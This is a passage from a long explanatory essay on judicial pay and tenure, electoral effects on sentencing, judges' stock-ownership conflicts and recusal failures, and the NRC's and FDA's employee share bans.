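The judge has lost roughly a quarter of the salary's original value and would need a 34 percent raise to recover it. Congress could not have passed a law cutting the salary by a quarter, but it can cause the same loss by leaving it unchanged.

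Chief Justice John Roberts calculated that the real value of federal judges' pay had fallen by 23.9 percent since 1969, while the average American worker's had risen by 17.8 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay judges more*. Judges' real pay fell by about 0.7 percent a year over almost four decades.

Congress had tried to solve the problem with the Ethics Reform Act of 1989. The law limited judges' outside earnings and speaking fees, which many of them relied on. In 1987, 400 of 935 federal judges had reported income from teaching, speaking and other outside sources. In return for these limits, judges would get an automatic raise whenever ordinary federal employees did, based on private-sector wage growth and capped at 5 percent a year.

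Congress then blocked the judges' raises in 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1999. Judges missed two more, in 2007 and 2010, because Congress believed an older statute required it to approve each raise separately, and it didn't approve those two. A missed raise lowers every later salary. If the first four had each been 2.5 percent, judges would have stayed about 9 percent below the promised level indefinitely.

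Each of the blocking laws took effect before the raise it cancelled, so they looked valid under *Will*. In *Beer v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit nevertheless ruled for the judges by ten votes to two. The majority reasoned that the raises in *Will* had depended on recommendations and presidential discretion, so nobody could count on them. The 1989 law promised a definite amount, and judges had given up outside income to get it. The majority therefore held that Congress could withdraw the promise from future judges but not from those already serving. It found that judges were owed the 2007 and 2010 raises under the statute alone.

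The two dissenting judges agreed that federal judges were underpaid, but thought that the Supreme Court had already settled the question in *Will*. Under that decision, a raise has no protection until it becomes payable, however firmly Congress has promised it. The dissent seems to me to follow *Will* more faithfully, since the opinion in that case also described the earlier raises as automatic. The majority better explains the clause's purpose, because Congress had kept its side of the bargain only when convenient. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2013, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. Beer*, 2013).

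Even if judges' salaries kept pace with prices, Congress could still show displeasure in other ways. Entin and Jensen note that the clause does not stop Congress from cutting the courts' budget. Judges can care a good deal about the money that pays for clerks and secretaries, as the New Orleans bail case showed.

### Canada's pay commissions

Canada protects judges' pay mainly through procedure. In 1997 its Supreme Court decided the *Provincial Judges Reference*, a group of disputes that arose after Prince Edward Island, Alberta and Manitoba cut their judges' pay. It ruled that a government may raise, freeze or cut judges' salaries only after an independent commission has considered the matter. The government may reject the commission's recommendations if it gives reasons, and a court can review whether those reasons are rational. The commission must also meet every few years, so a government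 cannot simply leave salaries unchanged while inflation erodes them.

The Canadian system therefore takes account of a ten-year pay freeze, which the American clause does not, and permits cuts that the American clause forbids. Canadian judges have still been drawn into arguments about their own pay. Entin and Jensen cite a 2005 Canadian ruling on lawsuits that judges brought after several provinces rejected their commissions' advice.

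### What elections do to sentences

The best evidence on what life tenure does comes from state judges who lack it, because no one has assigned tenure at random. Trial judges in 39 states face elections, so researchers can compare how the same judge treats similar crimes early and late in a term. If judges ignored the risk of losing their jobs, their decisions should not vary with the date of the next election.

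Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, expected the need to win re-election to make judges harsher. Voters know little about most sentences, but they may well hear about a criminal who got a short sentence and offended again. They are much less likely to hear about someone who spent too long in prison. A judge who wants to stay in office therefore has more to fear from leniency than from harshness, even in a district whose voters are fairly lenient.

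They tested this on 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania during the 1990s. Judges there serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote without an opponent, so the pressure on them should be fairly weak. They adjusted for the recommended sentence, which reflects the offence and the defendant's record, and for other features of the case, such as a guilty plea. In one version, they also adjusted for lasting differences between judges.

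Judges about to face voters imposed sentences about three to four months longer than judges who had just won a term. The median sentence was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon estimate that the approach of elections added between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison in these cases. The higher figure is 5.9 percent of all the prison time the judges imposed.

*Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) is more convincing about the cause. It examined 18,447 cases of murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006 in Washington State, where judges serve four-year terms and can face challengers. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of the election cycle than at the beginning, a difference of about 10 percent of the average sentence. Judges also became 50 percent more likely to exceed the state's sentencing guideline range.

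Berdejó and Yuchtman found no similar pattern for less serious crimes, which attract less attention, or in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run on a different schedule. Most importantly, they found none among judges about to retire, who, like federal judges, did not have to worry about keeping their jobs. These findings make it less likely that the pattern came from other changes as elections approached, such as in the behaviour of prosecutors or the kinds of crime that reached court.

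Few of the Washington judges were at much risk of losing office. Sitting judges filed for re-election 456 times, and only 39 of those filings led to a contested primary. Even this small risk seems to have changed how long people spent in prison.

The effect appears in only some of the states that elect judges. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied one method to ten states. They confirmed the pattern in Pennsylvania and Washington and also found it in North Carolina. They ruled it out in Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky, and their results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive. In Virginia, the only one of the ten states that never elects its judges, sentencing did not change significantly as reappointment approached.

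Dippel and Poyker think competition is the best explanation. Challengers ran in 38 percent of judicial elections in North Carolina but only 10 percent in Minnesota. Kentucky fits this explanation less well, because its judges faced challengers about as often as Washington's, although their campaigns attracted far fewer donors. With only ten states, the explanation is little more than plausible. Still, it suggests that a limited term is less of a problem in itself than a real risk of losing the job over a decision.

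These studies probably understate the pressure on elected judges, because they detect only the part that grows during a term. A judge who worried about voters equally throughout a ten-year term would show no change. But the studies do not show which sentences were right. Someone who thinks judges are generally too lenient could see the months before an election as the time when judges finally do what the public wants.

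### Whether higher pay buys better judging

A second purpose of the guarantee against pay cuts is to persuade successful lawyers to become judges. In *Will*, the Supreme Court observed that private practice usually pays more, and said that a salary safe from reduction helps to attract able people. Recruitment depends on the level of pay as well as its security. Anderson and Helland find in *How Much Should Judges Be Paid?* that people have been making much the same claims about pay and the quality of judges for two hundred years.

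Falling pay may have affected who becomes a federal judge. Under President Eisenhower, in the 1950s, about 65 percent of new judges came from private practice, according to figures reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. By 2007 the share was below 40 percent, and about 60 percent came from the public sector. But presidents may also have started to prefer candidates with experience as judges or prosecutors, and the change does not prove that the newer judges are worse.

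Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, doubted there was a crisis. He pointed out on The Becker-Posner Blog (2007) that only eight appeals judges had resigned since 1981. He thought the debate overlooked the pension. A federal judge can retire at 65 after 15 years' service, or at 70 after 10, and receive the full salary for life without having contributed to the pension.

In *Are Judges Overpaid?*, Choi, Gulati and Eric Posner argue that higher salaries can improve judging in only two ways. Higher pay gives judges more to lose, but this matters only if someone can punish poor work, which life tenure rules out for federal judges. Higher pay also attracts more applicants, but this helps only if the people who choose judges can recognise the good ones, so the benefit is uncertain.

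*A raise that's hard to justify*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a comparison of judges on the highest courts of the fifty states found that the better-paid ones were no more independent, and that their opinions were neither more numerous nor stronger. Scott Baker, the law professor who wrote the article, had studied federal appeals judges and estimated how much income each had given up to take the job. Some had given up a fortune and others very little. The amount made no difference to how they voted in controversial cases, how quickly they decided or how often other judges cited them.

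These results suggest that paying the same judges more would not make them work better. They are weaker evidence about recruitment, because both studies include only judges who had accepted the salary on offer, and not the lawyers who turned the job down or never considered it. Large pay cuts could still do harm. Before 1989, many federal judges made up for modest salaries with speaking fees, which create conflicts of interest.

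### The costs of life tenure

The main drawback of life tenure is that bad judges are hard to remove. In 1788, before the Constitution was ratified, an opponent writing as Brutus complained that no power stood above federal judges to correct their decisions or remove them. Impeachment is a remedy for serious wrongdoing and is of little use against a judge who is slow, careless or no longer able to do the work well. Higher courts can reverse such a judge's rulings but cannot dismiss the judge, so a poor appointment may last for decades.

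The generous pension reduces this problem a little, since a judge who qualifies can stop working without losing any salary. According to *Hatter*, at the time Congress changed the Social Security rules in 1983, a judge who left before 65 received nothing from the pension scheme. This gave judges a financial reason to stay until retirement age but not beyond it. The arrangement is expensive, and judges who enjoy the work or the power can still stay on.

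Another early critic, the Federal Farmer, objected that the pay guarantee ignored falling prices. Congress might reasonably raise salaries during a war, then want to lower them once money became scarce again. Congress faced this problem in the Great Depression, when it cut the salaries of judges without constitutional protection but had to leave the others' pay alone, according to Justia's *Compensation*. Prices have rarely fallen for long since then, so this drawback has been small.

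Life tenure also gives up any benefit of making judges answer to the public. The Center for Effective Government, a research centre at the University of Chicago, describes a conflict between keeping judges free of improper influence and making officials answer for their decisions. Elections hold some judges to account. *Electoral Connection in Court* finds that, in districts that were becoming more conservative, trial judges who did not change their sentencing were less likely to win re-election. This pressure is desirable if sentencing should follow local opinion, but it is a serious defect for a defendant whose case comes up in an election year.

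A judge with a guaranteed salary and life tenure may still want a promotion. Judge Woodrough, who lost his tax case in 1939, had been a federal trial judge before his appointment to the appeals court. The president chooses whom to promote and the Senate decides whether to confirm them, so an ambitious trial judge has a reason to please both.

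## Judges who own shares in the companies before them

A guaranteed salary and life tenure don't prevent conflicts of interest from a judge's own investments. Federal judges in the United States may own shares in individual companies, but they must recuse themselves from any case where one of those companies is a party. This rule, in 28 U.S.C. § 455, applies to Supreme Court justices as well as trial and appeals judges.

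The rule for judges is much stricter than the one for the executive branch. An agency official with $14,000 of a company's stock can usually work on a matter involving that company, but a judge with a single share must leave the case, because § 455 covers ownership "however small". Shares owned by the judge's spouse or by a minor child living at home count too. The parties can't agree to let the judge stay, although they can waive an objection based only on appearances.

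The rules are looser for other investments. A judge can own a mutual fund and hear cases about the companies in it, unless the judge helps to manage the fund. The rules also treat lending a company money differently from owning part of it. Owning one share of Halliburton or Transocean would have disqualified Judge Barbier, but *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes an appeals court ruling that his debentures (a type of corporate bond) in the two companies did not require him to step aside.

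The law is vaguer about shares in a company that is not a party but could gain or lose from the ruling, such as a competitor. A judge who owns such shares must recuse only if the outcome could "substantially" affect the investment.

Judges who discover a conflict after putting substantial time into a case can sometimes stay on the case by selling the shares, but only if the outcome could not have substantially affected the holding.

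### How courts look for conflicts

Judges must by law keep track of their own investments and make a reasonable effort to know about those of their spouse and children. They then list the companies whose cases they can't hear. A company that is a party to a case files a statement naming its parent company and any listed company that owns at least 10 percent of its stock. Software compares these names with the judge's list. If it finds a match, the judge steps aside and the court gives the case to another judge. The lower courts have used this software since 2007, according to Above the Law's *Supreme Court Adopts New Process To Avoid Conflicts Of Interest* (2026).

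Suppose a judge's husband owns shares in Alphabet and someone sues YouTube, which Alphabet owns. A check of the judge's conflict list will catch this only if the judge has listed Alphabet, YouTube's lawyers have named it as the parent company, and the two spellings match. If the husband's broker bought the shares last week, the list may be out of date.

### The *Wall Street Journal* investigation

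In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. According to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*, reporters checked the shares listed on the financial disclosure forms of about 700 district and appeals judges for 2010 to 2018 against civil case dockets.

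Few outsiders could have done this earlier, because the forms were not online and sometimes took years to obtain. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, had been requesting them since 2017. It gave the reporters an early look at its database, according to the University of Wisconsin law library's blog, WisBlawg (2021).

About two-thirds of federal district judges had disclosed owning individual shares, and roughly a fifth of those judges had heard at least one case they should have recused themselves from, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases*. Rodney Gilstrap, chief judge of a federal trial court in Texas, had 138 such cases, a fifth of the total. The other 130 judges with such cases averaged about four each.

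Some judges blamed their clerks, or said the software had failed to match misspelled names on their lists. Others said they had only done something minor, such as confirming a settlement, but the law makes no exception for minor work. Several wrongly believed they could ignore shares in an account run by a money manager. Gilstrap thought he did not have to recuse himself when a case needed little or no action from him, or when a trust created for his wife held the shares. Legal ethics experts told the reporters he was wrong on both points.

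Julia Smith Gibbons, an appeals judge, wrote an opinion in favour of Ford in a trademark dispute. A financial adviser had bought Ford shares for her husband's retirement account after the oral arguments, so a check at the start of the case would not have found them. She said she had misunderstood the rule about a spouse's shares.

After the reporters contacted them, 56 judges said they would notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, so some of those cases might have to go to new judges. The main proven harm from the missed conflicts is probably that decisions the parties had thought were final were left in doubt.

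### Whether the shares changed any rulings

When the parties contested a motion, about two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. (The ABA Journal gives this figure as two-thirds of the judges, a different finding.) The figure means little unless we know how often the same companies win before judges who own none of their shares. Large companies can afford good lawyers and may win most contested motions anyway. If they normally won 65 percent, the shares would have made almost no difference, but a normal rate of 45 percent would make the result alarming.

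Many of the possible gains were probably also tiny. Suppose a judge owns $10,000 of stock in a company worth $50 billion, and a ruling costs the company $100 million. If the share price falls in proportion, by 0.2 percent, the judge loses $20. The stakes would be much higher for a judge with $500,000 in a small company that could lose its only valuable patent.

Some judges may not have known about the shares, in which case the shares can't have influenced them. But a judge who gives this excuse is also admitting that they had not kept track of their family's investments.

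The *Journal* found no evidence that judges were deciding cases to make money, according to Darrell Issa's website. Issa, a Republican congressman who was pushing for tighter disclosure rules at the time, had little reason to play down the problem. A better test would compare judges who own shares in a company with colleagues in the same courthouse who don't, since courts assign many cases at random.

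Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged in the Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2021) that the judges had broken an ethics rule, but he calculated 99.97 percent compliance based on the 2.5 million civil cases that federal trial courts received over the nine years. That figure overstates compliance, because most of those cases could never have created a conflict. It would be more useful to compare the 685 cases in which judges failed to step aside with the number in which they did step aside because of shares, which Roberts left out. The system missed half of all conflicts if judges stepped aside in another 685 cases, but about 1 percent if they did so in 68,000.

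Not all of the 685 cases involved forgotten old investments. The watchdog group CREW, which criticised the chief justice's reply, notes in *Justice Roberts gets it wrong* that 61 judges traded shares in a party while its case was under way.

### The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act

Congress responded with the *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* (2022), which made judges' investments easier to see but did not change § 455. It requires the courts' administrative office to put each judge's annual report in a searchable online database within 90 days of the filing deadline. Judges must also report individual trades by the same deadlines as senior executive officials. The *Judicature* article *The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* adds that trades of $1,000 or less are exempt and that a late report can cost the judge $200.

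The courts opened the database in November 2022, two days ahead of the legal deadline. Fix the Court (2022), a group that campaigns for stricter judicial ethics, soon found that searching it by company name was unreliable. At least 32 judges owned Amazon shares, but a search for "Amazon" missed six of them because they had written only the stock market abbreviation "AMZN".

Delay has been a bigger problem. On the August 2025 deadline, the database held only 26 percent of the reports for 2024, according to Fix the Court's *It's Disclosure Deadline Day* (2025). Fix the Court's *The Judiciary Posted Only Half of the Required Disclosures* (2026) found that a year later it held 49.6 percent of the newest reports, or 1,184 of about 2,388. Some of the gap is legitimate, because 5 to 10 percent of judges get an extension. Most reports do appear eventually, and by August 2026 the database had about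 87 percent of those for 2024.

Fix the Court blames the delay on a small staff, a slow process for hiding private details, a change of software and the lack of any penalty for the administrative office. Congress gave the office no extra money for the work. Judges are not the main cause, since more than 99 percent of them file.

A judge's financial report is of little use to someone whose case ended before it appeared. The report for 2025 is due online in August 2026, so shares held in January 2025 might not appear for 19 months. The trade reports remove much of this delay, but only if judges file them on time. *The Ethics Successes and Shortcomings That Marked 2025* (Roth, 2025) says that Justice Samuel Alito filed one six months late.

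### The Supreme Court

Recusal is a bigger problem at the Supreme Court because nobody can replace a missing justice. If one justice recuses, the other eight can split 4–4, which leaves the lower court's decision in place. In 2008 four justices recused themselves from *American Isuzu Motors v. Ntsebeza*, a $400 billion lawsuit, and the Court affirmed the lower court's ruling without a hearing, as Turley (2026) recalls in *Justice and Justices' Investments Should Be Blind*.

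The Supreme Court adopted a written ethics code in 2023 but still relied on each justice's staff to find conflicts. In January 2026, Alito withdrew from a case about oil companies' liability for damage to the Louisiana coast, less than a week before oral argument. A company whose shares he owned had said it would not take part in the case at the Supreme Court, but it was still a party in the lower courts. Howe, in *Supreme Court updates recusals process*, reports that only Alito and Roberts still owned individual shares then.

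The next month the Court announced its own conflict-checking software, almost two decades after the lower courts began using theirs. Under the rules of the Supreme Court (2026), in force since March 16, lawyers must list all the parties from the lower court and give ticker symbols for any listed companies. This should catch a case like the Louisiana one. It may also prevent unnecessary recusals. Alito stepped aside from two Johnson & Johnson petitions in late 2025 although he had sold his shares two years earlier, according to Fix the Court's *Are SCOTUS Filers Following the New Stock Rules* (2026).

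The software could not have settled whether Alito should hear Boulder, Colorado's climate change lawsuit against Suncor Energy and ExxonMobil, one of dozens of similar cases with possibly billions of dollars at stake. Alito owned shares in neither company but had holdings in ConocoPhillips and Phillips 66, according to ABC News' *Alito steps aside in a major climate case after scrutiny* (2026). He took part in February when the Court agreed to hear the case, resisted calls to recuse, and withdrew on September 28, a week before the argument.

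Alito said the Court's legal office had told him he could stay on the case, and that recusal was merely "prudent", as quoted in Reason's *Justice Alito Says Recusal in Suncor Energy v. Boulder County* (2026). He may well have been right about the strict rule, which applies to shares in the parties. But the law also covers interests that the outcome could substantially affect, and no program can decide whether a ruling on Suncor would substantially affect ConocoPhillips.

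### Recusal compared with a ban

A recusal rule works only if someone notices every conflict. Suppose a court catches 95 percent of them, and a judge has ten a year. Over ten years the court will miss about five, and the chance of missing none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. Under a ban on individual shares, an ethics officer checks the judge's portfolio once and again whenever it changes, and doesn't have to predict which companies will come to court. A ban also makes violations easier for outsiders to find. The *Journal*'s reporters had to compare disclosure forms with court dockets, but under a ban they would have needed only the forms.

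A ban also removes the argument over competitors, because a judge with no oil shares doesn't need to estimate how a climate ruling would affect their value. Judges would still sometimes have to recuse themselves for other reasons. Roth notes that four justices withdrew from a case in May 2025 because of their agreements with the publisher Penguin Random House. A share ban would not have affected those agreements.

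The Free Law Project proposed a ban on individual shares for all federal judges in *FLP Congressional Testimony on Financial Disclosures* (2021). A House bill introduced in August 2026 would bar judges, their spouses and their dependent children from owning or trading shares, with penalties of up to half the portfolio's value, according to QuorumCivic's *Congress moves to ban stock trading by federal officials and their families*.

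A weaker bill was closer to a vote in early December. ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) reports that it would stop members of Congress, the president, the vice president and Supreme Court justices from buying shares, and require them to give a week's notice before selling any. A ban on buying would not have prevented the Suncor problem, because Alito's wife inherited the energy shares and wants to keep them.

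Her position illustrates one reasonable objection to a full ban, that it restricts people who never chose public office. Another is that the problem is small. The *Journal* found about 76 cases a year and no proof of a biased ruling, and better software might catch most of these cases without forcing some 2,400 judges to rearrange their savings.

A ban might also discourage good candidates, who often give up a higher income to become judges and might have to sell a family investment as well. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is probably small for listed shares, because judges already qualify for the tax deferral on forced sales and can put the money into broad funds. An investor who moves from 20 individual companies to a fund of 500 gives up the chance to pick winners but is better diversified. The concern is stronger for a share in a family business, which a judge may be unable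 to sell at a fair price.

Funds are an imperfect substitute. Turley points out that judges still know which industries their funds invest in, and § 455 has no equivalent of the executive branch's $50,000 limit on funds that concentrate on one industry. He would prefer justices to use blind trusts, in which a trustee trades without telling the owner what the trust holds. But according to Patrice (2021), in *Federal Judges Make Tidy Profit Ruling In Favor Of Companies They Own*, the code of conduct did not let judges put their shares in such trusts. Choosing not to know what one owns is also hard to reconcile with a legal duty to know it. A broad fund avoids that problem and is cheaper.

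## Share bans for nuclear and drug regulators

Two American safety agencies already have the kind of ban that Congress is considering for judges. Many NRC employees may not own shares in the nuclear industry's main companies. Employees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and regulates much of the country's food, generally may not own shares in companies that depend heavily on products the agency regulates. Both bans also cover employees' spouses and minor children.

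The bans apply in addition to § 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. An NRC engineer who owns shares in a company the ban doesn't cover may still have to stay out of decisions that affect it.

The NRC explained its current ban in *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994). It wanted the public to trust its decisions and to know that staff were not trading on confidential information. It also wanted to avoid widespread recusals, a practical concern for an agency that oversees a single industry. If a third of the engineers who check reactor cooling systems each owned $30,000 of Duke Energy stock, the NRC would struggle to staff the safety review of a Duke reactor.

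### Who may not own nuclear shares

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* applies the share ban to the NRC's commissioners, inspector general and senior executives. It lets the agency extend the ban to other jobs if the agency decides this is needed to keep the public's confidence.

In August, the NRC (2026) updated its list of jobs covered by the ban. The list includes everyone in the top two ordinary pay grades, GG-14 and GG-15, in the office that licenses reactors. It also includes the agency's lawyers and its resident inspectors at power plants, whatever their grade. Ordinary staff in personnel and computing may own any shares, subject to § 208.

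The ban used to cover more junior staff. In March 2016 the NRC applied it to staff at GG-13 and above in the reactor offices and at GG-12 and above in the regional offices, except support staff. A GG-13 engineer in the licensing office can now own $15,000 of an applicant's shares and, under the small-holding exemption, still review its application. The ban's text in the Code of Federal Regulations still dates from 1994, so the NRC needed only to edit its list of jobs to make this change.

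Most temporary experts are exempt from the ban. The exceptions are the judges who hear disputes over licences and the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that advises on reactor safety.

### The list of companies

At least once a year, the NRC must publish a list of the companies whose securities these employees may not own. The list must include companies that hold or have applied for reactor licences, reactor manufacturers, engineering firms that serve nuclear plants, major nuclear fuel businesses, and the parent companies of all of these. The January 2025 list (NRC, 2025) includes obvious names such as Duke Energy and Constellation Energy, but also General Electric, Honeywell and the mining company Barrick Gold, which few investors would think of as nuclear stocks.

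Owning even a single share breaks the rule. The ban also covers bonds, options and bets that a share price will fall. This makes it stricter than the rule for judges, which let Judge Barbier keep his bonds in two companies involved in his case. The stricter rule makes sense for a safety agency, since bondholders can lose heavily if a half-built reactor never gets its licence. Bonds from a city or state that part-owns a reactor are allowed unless they are mainly meant to pay for a reactor or a low-level waste site.

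An energy or utility fund goes on the list if more than 25 percent of its assets are in banned securities. The test doesn't apply to general funds. An engineer with $20,000 in a utility fund that has 40 percent of its assets in banned securities must sell the holding, although only $8,000 of it is in those securities. A colleague with $500,000 in a broad fund can keep it if 2 percent of the fund is in the same securities, which amounts to $10,000. The colleague has more money in the nuclear industry, but a change in the industry's fortunes would barely affect the value of the fund because the other 98 percent is invested elsewhere.

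New employees have 90 days to sell any banned shares. The same deadline applies after the NRC adds a company to the list, or after an employee acquires banned shares through marriage, inheritance or a gift. In those later cases the employee must also report the shares within 30 days. Until the sale, the employee must stay out of any matter that would affect the shares' value.

The NRC's chairman can extend the deadline in cases of undue hardship. The chairman can also waive the ban if public confidence doesn't require it or if the law prevents a sale. The NRC's *Prohibited Securities* (2022) gives the examples of a trustee who refuses an employee's request to sell and a spouse whose stock options can't yet be exercised. Once the obstacle disappears, the employee has 90 days to get rid of the holding. Temporary experts can also get a waiver for substantial financial hardship, partly because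 they can't defer the tax on a forced sale.

### Reactor start-ups without public shares

The ban applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In January 2025 the list included Kairos Power, X-energy and TerraPower, reactor developers whose shares the public could not buy at the time. The NRC (2024) had listed Oklo, another developer, a year before it added the company's stock symbol.

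A start-up still has to fall into one of the categories, for example by applying for a licence or selling reactors. TerraPower was not on the January 2024 list and appeared as a new entry in January 2025. Aalo, Natura, Last Energy and Fermi America appear in an NRC list of reactor projects with planned applications, but none was on the January 2025 list of banned securities. Later updates may have added them. Until the NRC adds a company to the banned list, an NRC employee can legally own part of it.

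The criminal statute makes this gap less serious, because its $15,000 exemption applies only to publicly traded securities. An engineer may own $500 of shares in an unlisted start-up but must stay out of its licence application. This depends on the engineer noticing the conflict, which many federal judges failed to do.

Minority investors are a harder case. The list includes a reactor company's parent but not a technology company that owns 10 percent of it. The omission hardly matters if the investor is very large, since one reactor licence would barely change its share price. It matters more if the investor is a small company and its stake in the reactor company makes up much of its value.

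### What the NRC's auditors found

The *Audit of the NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* (2021), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, examined whether the NRC was enforcing the ban. Employees moving into a covered job must sign a form stating whether they or their families own banned securities, but the audit found that the agency often couldn't locate these forms.

The auditors asked for 171 forms and received 14, including five that employees had completed after starting the job. The auditors then searched the agency's ethics database for 60 people who had recently joined, moved or left and who probably came under the ban. The database had no form for 51 of them.

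That is a failure rate of 85 percent, but the auditors chose the sample by judgment, not at random, so it isn't an estimate for the whole agency. A missing form means only that the NRC had no easy way of knowing whether someone owned banned shares.

The causes were administrative. The legal and personnel offices each thought the other should collect forms from employees who changed jobs. When the NRC moved to a new database in 2019, nobody transferred the old forms. Under the agency's written guidance, employees had to return the form only if they owned banned securities, but the form itself called for everyone to certify whether they owned any. Employees received training on the ban only once, when they joined.

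Some employees owned banned securities. Between 2019 and 2021, two people in covered jobs asked for waivers for securities they had acquired in 2009. A separate investigation found that an employee had held banned securities for five years and learned of the rule only after a promotion to a job that required financial disclosure. The audit doesn't report that any of these holdings affected a safety decision.

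Until 1994, the NRC required employees to certify every year that they were complying with the share ban. It dropped the requirement because the certificates had "rarely revealed violations". That was weak evidence that they were useless, since an annual reminder may also prevent violations. An employee who had to sign a form every year would probably not have gone five years without hearing of the ban.

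The auditors made six recommendations, including annual training and a return to yearly certification. The NRC's 2022 handbook fixes the confusion between the two offices by making the personnel office collect the forms and the legal office keep them. But it still requires the form only when someone takes up a covered job.

### The FDA's test of sales

The FDA regulates far more companies than the NRC, so it uses a formula to decide which ones its staff may not hold shares in. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests applicable to employees of the Food and Drug Administration* bans financial interests in any "significantly regulated organization". The FDA defines this on its website as a company that made at least 10 percent of its previous year's sales from products the agency regulates.

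A conglomerate with $80 billion of sales, $6 billion of them from medical devices, falls below the 10 percent threshold, at 7.5 percent. A company with $20 million of sales, $2 million of them from devices, meets it. The threshold makes more sense if the aim is to cover the shares whose prices depend most on FDA decisions than if it is to cover the companies that do the most business under FDA rules.

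The ban includes a company with no sales of regulated products if it works mainly in FDA-regulated fields, or if its research is reasonably expected to lead to a regulated product. This matters because a young biotechnology company's whole value may depend on one approval before it has sold anything. An older version of the ban, in the FDA's *Listing of U.S. Industries*, included companies without such sales only if they worked "solely" in those fields, so it might not have covered a start-up with a side business in software.

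The formula also covers companies that few people associate with drug regulation, because the FDA regulates food and cosmetics. The FDA's *Listing of Prohibited Investment Funds* includes single-stock funds that track Walmart, Costco and Starbucks, along with many health care and consumer goods funds. But the FDA doesn't automatically ban shares in technology companies that provide digital health tools. Its ethics officials check those shares against the employee's particular job.

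The agency publishes a searchable list of banned companies and updates it monthly. The list includes only publicly traded companies, so employees must work out for themselves whether a private company meets the definition, or ask an ethics official. The NRC's list is more helpful here because it includes private companies.

### Exceptions at the FDA

Junior employees who don't have to file financial disclosure reports may, together with their families, own up to $15,000 of shares in a banned company, valued when they acquired the shares or joined the agency. They must own less than 1 percent of the company, and banned companies must make up less than half of the family's investments. If the shares later rise above $15,000, employees can keep them but may have to recuse themselves.

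All employees and their spouses can keep a pension or other benefit from working for a regulated company, which may include company shares and stock options. This is a large exception for a recruit from a drug company, but the recruit must still obey § 208. The FDA's drug centre warns applicants in the *Prohibited Financial Interests Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees* (2023) that an investment in any drug company may prevent them from doing the main parts of the job, because competitors' applications and general guidance to the industry can also create conflicts. The warning applies even to shares the employee has been promised but does not yet own.

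The FDA can also grant exceptions in unusual circumstances. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*, these don't include inheriting the shares, receiving them as a gift, or a broker buying them without the employee's involvement.

The ban doesn't apply to special Government employees, the government's temporary experts. Many of the outside scientists on the FDA's advisory committees have this status. They discuss whether a drug is safe and effective and often vote on it. They must still obey § 208, though they can get waivers more easily than regular employees can.

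The case for exempting FDA advisers is that the best specialists in a rare disease may all have ties to the few companies working on it, and that FDA staff make the final decision. Yet the NRC applies its ban to its reactor safety committee, with waivers for hardship, so a ban on advisers is at least workable. It is probably easier in the nuclear industry, which has fewer companies to avoid.

### One family's portfolio under both bans

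The table uses a hypothetical family with $157,000 of investments. In the middle column, one parent is a GG-14 engineer who reviews reactors at the NRC. In the last column, that parent is instead an FDA drug reviewer who files financial disclosure reports.

| Holding | NRC engineer | FDA reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 of Constellation Energy shares | Sell | Keep |
| $2,000 of shares in Kairos Power, owned by the spouse | Sell | Keep |
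| $10,000 in Vanguard's utilities fund | Sell | Keep |
| $5,000 of shares in the drug company Eli Lilly | Keep | Sell |
| $6,000 of Walmart shares | Keep | Sell |
| $4,000 of shares in a private biotechnology company with no sales | Keep | Sell |
| $10,000 in Vanguard's health care fund | Keep | Sell |
| $12,000 of Moderna shares from the spouse's former job there | Keep | Keep only if they don't seriously conflict with the reviewer's work |
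| $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market | Keep | Keep |

The NRC engineer has to sell $20,000 of investments. The FDA reviewer has to sell $25,000, or $37,000 if that includes the Moderna shares, which is likely for someone who reviews vaccines. A junior FDA employee who files no reports could keep the Lilly, Walmart and biotechnology shares, provided the family owned less than 1 percent of the biotechnology company.

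Without either ban, the family could keep all its holdings. The engineer could review an application from Constellation, because an $8,000 stake is below the statute's ceiling, but not one from Kairos, because its shares are not publicly traded. For this family, the bans mainly rule out small stakes in listed companies, which would not have required recusal under § 208.

The cost to the family is modest because they can move the money into broad funds and, with a certificate of divestiture, defer the capital gains tax.

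### Whether officials' shares affect what they do

The best-known evidence concerns a different agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In 2009 its inspector general reported on suspicious trading by two of its enforcement lawyers. He later told Congress that the SEC had no system that could track its employees' trades, according to Rajgopal and White's research summary, *Stock Trades of SEC Employees* (2017).

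For *Stock Trades of Securities and Exchange Commission Employees* (2017), Rajgopal and White obtained the staff's trading records through a freedom of information request. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the shares the staff bought and betting against the ones they sold. In US stocks, this strategy would have beaten the return expected for its level of risk by about 8.5 percent a year. Institutional Investor's *Study* put the number of SEC employees in the data at 3,500 and reported that copying company insiders' trades would have earned about 6 percent.

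Nearly all of the advantage came from sales. Staff tended to sell shares that then did badly, but they were no better than ordinary investors at choosing what to buy. The SEC said this was partly because employees had to sell their shares in a company when they were assigned to a secret investigation of it. Gandel (2014), in *Does the SEC force its employees to insider trade*, reported that compliance staff approved such sales.

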